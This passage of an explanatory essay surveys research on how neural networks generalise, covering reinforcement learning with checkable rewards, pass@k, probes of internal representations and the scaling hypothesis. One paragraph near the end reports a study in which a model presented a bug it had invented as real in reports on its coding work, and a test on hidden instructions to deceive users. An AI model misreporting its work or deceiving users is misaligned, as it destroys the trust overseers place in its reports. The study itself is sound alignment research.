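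The lower group scored below chance because those copies did not answer in the required multiple-choice format. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model relearns a format, not whether it acquires knowledge or reasoning. All 80 copies also kept most of what the original model had learned, so we can't infer from them how much 80 complete pretraining runs would differ.

The copies' ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, even though their MMLU scores formed two. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss perform alike, which seems to conflict with this result, but they did not repeat their large runs with different seeds. Their three large models followed the same curve, which suggests that luck had little effect on those scores, though three runs could easily miss an outcome that occurs one time in five. Their benchmarks also average over many questions,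 so good and bad luck on separate skills may partly cancel out.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete pretraining runs, though with smaller models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. At the smaller sizes, some models never learned to continue a repeated list of numbers. At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten models of each size did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The timing varied considerably between seeds.

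Baherwani and colleagues also found that the probability of the right answer jumped when several attention heads began attending to the right positions, such as the previous token or the earlier copy of the list. They then took the saved version of a model from just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after it. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the network could evidently already use the right information before the heads attended to it.

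This would explain why chance has such a large effect. Until several heads attend to the right positions, having one do so may help little, so gradient descent has little to guide it, as with parity. Small differences at the start can then decide when, or whether, the pattern forms. Havlík cites a 2021 experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the outcome as much as replacing all the starting weights.

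Size may help because a larger network has more heads, which makes it more likely that one starts close to a useful pattern. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial task in which each output was the parity of 3 bits out of 16. Networks trained from different seeds learned the outputs in different orders, with a sudden drop in loss for each output. Adding heads made learning more efficient, but making each head larger helped little beyond a certain point. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. A design that mixes tokens without attention learned the correct pattern about ten times better than a transformer, although they tested this on only one artificial task. A better design might therefore provide at least some of the benefit of a larger network's extra chances with fewer resources.

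## Does reinforcement learning create general capability or bring out what pretraining left?

A network that learns by prediction depends on examples from someone else. In reinforcement learning, the network's own actions produce the data, so it may discover things that nobody showed it. This method has produced the strongest players of several board games. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at using what they learned in pretraining.

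### Games and generated worlds

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play with the same algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. When the reward depends on one game, as it also did for OpenAI Five, training strengthens whatever wins that game, whether or not it is useful elsewhere.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained on a far wider range of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. Each task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced this design with the first XLand. Tasks can require the agent to experiment, use tools or share the work with another player.

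The agent can attempt a task several times. The world resets between attempts but the agent's memory does not, so it can use one attempt to find out how things work and the next to succeed. Rewarding success under these conditions, which researchers call meta-reinforcement learning, favours a procedure for learning new tasks. The trained agent adapted to unfamiliar XLand tasks within a few attempts. As in the regression experiments with large pools, there were too many training tasks to memorise.

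The Adaptive Agent is therefore more general than AlphaZero, but only inside XLand, its simulated world. Training there would not help it translate a sentence, and nobody has built a generator for all the tasks people care about. Pretraining on text already exposes a language model to a much wider range of tasks, which is why developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models.

### Learning from checkable answers

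The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a solution to a problem, and a program checks it, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the model's code. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of G attempts at each problem and gives attempt i an "advantage":

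A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. This happens most often on the problems from which the model has most to learn. A model that solves a problem with probability p fails all G attempts with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight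 attempts, that probability is 85 per cent when p is 2 per cent, and more than 99 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent.

### How pass@k separates reliability from reach

Researchers measure what a model can reach by giving it many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is an average over all the problems in the benchmark. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the others.

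| Attempts (k) | Base model (per cent) | Trained model (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 45 |
| 8 | 15 | 50 |
| 35 | 51 | 50 |
| 256 | 99 | 50 |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve half the problems, so it can never score above 50 per cent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such crossings in real models. On mathematics problems, it compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama with 8 billion) to versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative questions, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming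 and on mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

They also trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. All the scores below are percentages.

| Training steps | Trained problems, pass@1 | Trained problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
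| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled first-attempt accuracy on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised first-attempt accuracy by 16.4 points on the trained problems but only 3.2 on new ones, and most of the loss in pass@256 occurred then. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from training for too long on too few problems. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried scored very slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the new problems, though none was clearly better.

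On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question competition paper, the base model solved 23 questions in at least one attempt. A trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more questions lost all their correct solutions during training than gained a first one.

The test can also detect when training extends a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues examined a model trained by distillation, which uses solutions written by a stronger model, and found that it beat its base model at every k.

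### Objections to large k

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues allowed. But they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had solved 25 very hard ones, and its reasoning was sound in at least one solution to 24 of them. On AIME, the same was true of five out of six questions, leaving out one doubtful case. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes all its tests.

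A language model gives every possible token some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. Still, there is no sharp line between a solution the base model "has" and one it lacks. The practical question is how unlikely a solution can be before training fails to find it.

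Pass@k on single problems also understates the value of reliability. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task in 35 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 2 per cent of the time needs about 10¹⁷ attempts on average. Training that raised the per-step rate from 2 to 90 per cent would barely change pass@256 on each step, because the weaker model already has a 99 per cent chance of getting a step right at least once in 256 tries, but it would bring the whole task within reach.

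Experiments on combining skills suggest that this matters in practice. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 2 × (3 + 7) = 20. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-weight model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69 per cent accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning.

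### Problems the base model cannot solve

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is to look at tasks on which the base model fails. ProRL, a study published in May 2025, trained for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does badly, in this case letter puzzles on a grid. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that ProRL's gains continued throughout training on some difficult tasks but levelled off on other tasks.

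ProRL used a broad mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell where a new ability came from. Sun and colleagues therefore invented a programming language, which could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They based it on an old puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

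Ordinary training with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress, as the formula for the advantage predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost none passing every test. But the few that did gave training something to reinforce when Sun and colleagues returned to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct. Then accuracy rose sharply, as it had with parity, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

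On a harder family of puzzles from the same game, partial credit never produced a fully correct program. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were of the right kind. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the colour sequences, but equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of algebra problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve chains of three to five problems, but only if it had first seen examples of chains of two. Without those examples, the model made no progress, although it could solve each part separately.

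Cai and colleagues provided the missing successes in another way. In each of three rounds, a stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the weaker model's ability, and the weaker model learned from these before reinforcement learning began. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed every attempt in 538 cases, and 226 of these became solvable. But the total number unsolved fell only to 350, so 38 cases that the base models could solve must have become unsolvable. The base models would probably also have solved some of the 538 by luck if given another 256 attempts. Because the new solutions came partly from a teacher, the result does not show what reward can do alone.

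The choice of training problems also matters. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on easy, hard or mixed problems from one mathematics collection. The table gives pass@128 as a percentage.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Mixed | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
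| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems roughly preserved the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts, while the other two mixtures narrowed it. With four times as much training on hard problems, overall pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) fell, but it kept rising on the problems that the starting model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones, so the gain was not visible in the average. Luck on repeated attempts cannot easily explain the gain, since it would have helped the model trained on mixed problems just as much, and that model did not show the same gain.

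Nguyen and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning usually stays close to the base model. If training moves the weights from θ₀ to θ and the change is small enough, a linear formula predicts the new outputs:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the difference between the real predictions and this approximation, measured by KL divergence, was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained on written solutions, it was 12.7 and 17.9. The models had different data and training, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts how a model uses its existing internal features and changes the features themselves very little.

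This helps explain the contrast with AlphaZero. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrowed the reach of a network pretrained mainly on a few of the digits, but not that of a network that started with random weights. A language model cannot start from random weights, because, as Yue and colleagues point out, there are far more possible texts than moves in Go, and a model without pretraining would almost never write anything that earned a reward. Pretraining makes it possible for the model to earn rewards, but also concentrates its attempts on the kinds of solution it has already learned.

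The newest evidence supports Yue and colleagues' account that ordinary training on mixed problems mainly makes existing solutions more reliable. It also shows that reinforcement learning can add new abilities when something helps the model achieve its first successes, such as partial credit, practice on closely related problems or a few examples from a teacher. Training must then spend enough time on the hard problems, and it may worsen performance on easier ones.

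Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger commercial coding model whose average score and best score over several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning, according to the developer's own measurements. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the comparison on leading commercial models because developers rarely release the base versions.

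### Does the gain carry over to other tasks?

A new ability may still be narrow. Sun and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-weight model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It passed 70 to 85 per cent of test problems at the trained level of difficulty, but fewer than 10 per cent at the hardest level. It succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time when it had to combine features it had learned separately, such as a moving container and gravity. When a problem needed a different kind of solution, it scored close to zero. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same failure in mathematics, where even combining two skills often failed.

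Transfer between subjects is uneven. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) took models trained in one of four subjects (mathematics, programming, database queries or general reasoning) and tested them on the other three. The trained model beat the base model in nine of the twelve combinations. Training in mathematics improved scores in all three other subjects, by up to 25.9 points, but training on database queries lowered mathematics scores by 4 points.

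Some apparent transfer is only a change in how the model formats its answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, first by imitating written examples and then through reinforcement learning. Imitation raised its score on a separate mathematics test from 13 to 55 per cent, largely because the model learned to present its answers in the required form. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65 per cent.

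All these subjects have answers that a program can check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also tested open-ended conversation, which has no single correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, using either an answer checker or a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences to score whole responses. Another language model judged the conversations. The scores are percentages.

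| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved conversation, but training on chat improved it much more. A model trained on a larger set of 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects did not close the gap, scoring 65.0 on conversation. The 2026 survey likewise reports that reasoning learned from checkable rewards helps much less with general question answering than with checkable problems.

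The chat-trained model improved at mathematics almost as much as the one trained on mathematics, although its training never used a correct answer. Most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 prompts. Better formatting explains little of it, since the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 to about 20 per cent. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise good reasoning. Even so, so little training on conversation seems unlikely to teach a model much new mathematics. It is more likely that the base model already knew how to solve these problems and that either kind of reward made it solve them more often.

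## Do today's large models contain general mechanisms or many narrow ones?

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model better at using what it learned in pretraining, then what pretraining leaves in the weights matters. A model that can answer questions about geography, arithmetic and grammar might have a few mechanisms that it applies to all three, or thousands of separate rules that each cover a small range of cases. Researchers can't tell which from the general factor in benchmark scores, so they look inside the network or test how it applies what it has learned to something new.

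### Two methods

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small extra model trained to read a particular fact from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that fact, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations to represent a different fact, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the output changes to match.

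The second method is the inductive bias probe, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025. They fine-tune a trained network, which means they train it a little further on a small set of new data. A few examples are consistent with many rules, so the way the network extends them to other cases shows which rules its earlier training favored. Suppose a network can predict how planets move, and researchers fine-tune it on the force of gravity at a few distances. By Newton's law, a planet twice as far from the sun is pulled with a quarter of the force. A network that had learned this law should predict the force correctly at other distances.

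### A board inside a game model

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and capture a line of the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

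Probes could read the contents of nearly every square from the network's activations. When the researchers changed the activations so that a disc appeared to belong to the other player, the network switched to predicting moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. The network was therefore using an internal record of the position, not just recalling similar lists of moves.

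But the network doesn't seem to update this record with one general rule. The position paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found many local rules instead. One of them applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

Local rules can still be enough for the whole game. A capture depends on where the new disc goes and which disc closes the other end of the line. An 8 × 8 board has at most 1,036 such pairs of squares, so about a thousand separate rules could track every possible game without error. They would not be enough for a 10 × 10 board, where a general rule for captures would still work. The network's rules are cruder than these, since the one about A4 checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not which player's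 discs are there.

### A shared workspace in Claude

The best evidence for a general mechanism in a large model comes from Anthropic's research on its own Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. It does this by averaging over a thousand samples of text:

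J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the list in the last layer at the same token or a later one. J_ℓ is the average effect that a small change at layer ℓ has on the last layer. Averaging over many contexts picks out concepts the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to.

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant":

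h′ = h + (c_ant − c_spider)(v_spider − v_ant)

The two v terms are the directions for the two words, and the c terms measure how strongly each is present. If "spider" had a strength of 3 and "ant" 0.5, the swap would give "spider" 0.5 and "ant" 3 and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

| Task | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
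| Legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France to China | Paris | Beijing |
| Main language of France | France to China | French | Chinese |
| Continent of France | France to China | Europe | Asia |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | English "big" to "long" | Chinese for "big" | Chinese for "long" |
| Author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
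| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The same swap from France to China changed the answers to several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. In the Chinese example, changing directions for English words changed an answer in Chinese, so the two languages share at least part of this calculation. Gurnee and colleagues compare these shared representations to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, where specialised parts of the brain exchange information through a small common store.

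The swaps often failed. Gurnee and colleagues tried them on 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The intended answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, swaps succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps failed most often when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. The model may handle those concepts outside the workspace, or the lens may not match the way the model represents them.

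In another experiment, most of what a probe detected had little direct effect on the model's answers, which shows why a probe alone can mislead. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built an ordinary probe for the unstated step and divided it into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it redirected 61 per cent of answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the workspace part fixed.

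The last row of the table shows a limit of the workspace. After the swap, the model named a French author but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must use another representation of the language when it writes. The same thing happened with line lengths. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65, but a swap of the same kind did not change where it broke lines when it continued the text.

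The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero and made translation and summarising worse than an intact Haiku 4.5's. It barely affected sentiment classification or scores on the MMLU knowledge test. A high MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that a model has a shared mechanism of this kind.

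Anthropic reports that pretraining alone produces the workspace. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude's weights, but the company has released its code and a demonstration on open models.

### Good predictions from a faulty map

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. Two routes that lead to the same intersection should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them differently. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained physically impossible streets, including some that passed over others.

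The faults mattered when the researchers forced the networks to make detours. Networks trained on efficient routes then often failed to reach the destination. Those trained on random walks through the city had a much more accurate map and handled detours far better, probably because random walks cover many places that efficient routes avoid. The accuracy of the next turn did not reveal this effect of the training data.

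These networks do not contradict the theorem that an agent competent at many goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Proposing a legal next turn is one narrow task, and the networks that failed at detours were not competent at many goals.

The 2025 study applied the inductive bias probe to a transformer trained on simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but after it was fine-tuned to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law. When a program searched for a simple formula to fit these force predictions, it found different wrong formulas for different samples of solar systems.

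A network could learn to predict orbits from their shapes without learning about forces, much as Kepler described the planets' elliptical paths decades before Newton explained them. That narrow solution would be enough to fit the training data. But the network may also have learned something closer to Newton's law that fine-tuning failed to use, so a failure on this test is weaker evidence than a success.

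In the same test, the Othello networks seemed to rely mainly on which moves were legal next, so they treated different boards with the same legal moves as similar. Li and colleagues had used probes to recover almost the whole board from the network, but the network does not necessarily use all of that information when it learns something new.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

Large language models also seem to do some arithmetic with many partial rules. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found collections of heuristics inside several models, including rules that apply only within a certain range of numbers. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly with a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92.

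Another part of the model computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the rough rule narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them ends in 5, so the two rules together give exactly 95. This requires much less memorisation than storing every sum, because there are only 100 pairs of last digits, compared with 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers.

It is still less general than the method people learn at school, which works for numbers of any length. Small networks trained only on addition modulo 113 learned a single trigonometric procedure, so training does not always produce a mixture of rules like the language model's. Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence that language models did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, as we would expect if the models' rules fitted the most familiar cases.

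A model could combine a general way of passing on results with narrow ways of calculating them. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens detected 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers. The intermediate results appeared in the shared workspace, but the model may have calculated each one with heuristics.

GPT-3 provides an early example of narrow rules. In all three attempts at each question, it correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have learned one procedure for adding any objects, or it may have learned enough separate rules to cover animals as well.

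### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull to show that identical outputs can come from different mechanisms. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Since the input is only a position, we can also draw every unit's response as a picture, which shows how the network builds up the image.

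The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The program then produced the next set by randomly changing the parents' networks, occasionally adding new units or connections. Visitors followed whatever interested them, without a fixed target. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues converted the first into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then replaced its weights with random ones. They trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, and its picture looked the same as the first network's.

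The bred network's early layers produced left-right symmetry, and its later layers used it to build the face. The whole network used only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contained many more patterns, jumbled together, and did not produce left-right symmetry until the output.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network represent what should be one concept, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

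Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network such changes distorted the picture without any clear meaning. The researchers found similar differences with a butterfly and an apple, and trained networks with a more conventional type of unit were just as disorganised. The contrast also appeared when many weights were changed at once in random directions, so it does not depend on looking at single weights.

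They suspect that the order of learning matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, so later features could build on it. They also cite a 2011 experiment that used the same evolutionary method to reproduce chosen Picbreeder images. The new networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

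However, the test of changing weights gives the bred network an advantage. Picbreeder changed weights at random in every generation, and visitors chose the images they liked, so networks that still drew good pictures after such changes would have had more descendants. Gradient descent did not select the second network in this way. Kumar and colleagues argue that the bred network would also be better at learning new images, but the test results are only indirect evidence of that.

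Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues repeated the Picbreeder experiment in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), replacing the human visitors with vision-language models, which process both images and text. Each session ran for 20 generations, and the models chose among 15 images in each one. One of the images they produced was a rougher skull. Changing its network's weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and it usually still looked like a skull, but no weight controlled a recognisable feature such as the mouth or an eye. This network was therefore somewhere between the two original ones.

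This is weak evidence about what caused the difference. Earle and colleagues examined only one skull network and judged the changes by eye. They compared it with the earlier network trained by gradient descent, which drew a different skull, instead of training a new one on their own picture. The search also had a goal, because the instructions asked the models to evolve images that resembled familiar objects. Akarsh Kumar, the first study's lead author, also worked on the second, so it was not fully independent.

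### From small networks to large ones

A network that draws one picture is a very small model of a system trained on trillions of tokens. It only had to draw one skull, so its training did little to favour a single rule for symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn that they are all symmetrical. The experiments on task diversity support this possibility.

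But a larger network also has room for more separate rules. Variety helps least on subjects that rarely appear in the training data, because the network sees few examples showing that a familiar rule applies there too. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect fractured knowledge to be most common at the frontiers of research, where little text exists, but they have not measured this in a large model.

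A set of narrow rules that covers every case a user will meet is as useful as one general rule. The thousand Othello rules, for example, would never make a mistake on an ordinary board. The difference matters when conditions change, as with a larger board or a forced detour, and when a model learns something new. If a model does arithmetic separately for calculus and physics, learning a better method in one subject will not improve its arithmetic in the other.

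Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that learning can carry over through the workspace. They trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its principles. They then tested it without interruptions on reports about coding work in which the record showed that the model had invented a bug. Its average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. When the researchers removed the lens directions for words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. In a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but the same kind of removal raised it only to 0.23. Some of the learning in the second test must therefore have depended on other parts of the network or on concepts that had not been removed.

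## Is scale on broad data enough, or is something else needed?

Researchers who agree that today's models mix general mechanisms with narrow ones still disagree about how to get more of the general kind. Some expect larger networks and more varied data to produce them. Others think current training lacks something essential, or that general intelligence is a distinct mechanism that a network either has or does not have.

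### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after GPT-3 appeared. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once engineers have a simple design they can enlarge almost without limit, they only need to train ever larger networks of that design on varied and difficult data. Sophisticated behaviour will then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. In a weaker version, which Gwern attributes to the DeepMind of 2020, size matters, but researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind, such as long-term memory or exploration.

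Gwern pictures a large network as a collection of many smaller models, of which those that memorise or rely on superficial patterns develop first. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, but it can't store all the arithmetic on the internet. With enough data, the stored sums would take up too much space, and the general procedure replaces them. Varma and colleagues later found a similar crossover in small networks.

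He also argues that a network cannot predict text perfectly without understanding it. His rough figures show what a model has to learn as its loss falls.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and basic punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| 2 | How to write sentences that start to make sense |
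| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Human performance |

The last improvements in text prediction are small but difficult. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt improves prediction even less. Gwern concluded that a model would have to understand what a person understands to predict any text as well as that person could.

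Gwern had doubts about this argument even in 2020. He thought a network might need more text than exists, or might use up its capacity on facts and never learn to reason. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he added that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although it is far less capable than a person. He suspects that people predict the important tokens better. If so, a model can match people's average performance without human understanding, because the average counts trivial and important tokens equally.

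The best recent evidence for the hypothesis is that scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent on the same harness between March and September 2026. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* described a sharp disagreement about it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected further scaling to reach human level, while Chollet held that language models were fundamentally incapable of general reasoning and only seemed to reason because they had seen so many problems. The 2026 scores are hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim in that form.

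They are weaker evidence that scale alone was responsible, because developers also changed their training methods and now use much more reinforcement learning. Gwern's version of the hypothesis allows for this. In 2020 he imagined a huge pretrained network as the core of an agent that practised thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning, and in 2025 he noted that this had roughly come true.

Gwern's other predictions have had mixed results. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) suggested that computers might be close to a sudden advance in proving theorems, and in September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He also predicted that the largest image models would become robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. By 2025 he considered this unproven, partly because researchers had turned to smaller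 models.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares the size of a network to the aperture of a telescope, and the amount of data to the exposure time. Increasing either one brings out finer detail. But the kind of data also matters, just as it matters where an astronomer points the telescope. For the networks that learned the map of New York, random walks were more useful training data than efficient taxi routes.

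### What might be missing

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to work on alternatives. The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* in Transformer, an online publication about AI, describes what they think current models lack.

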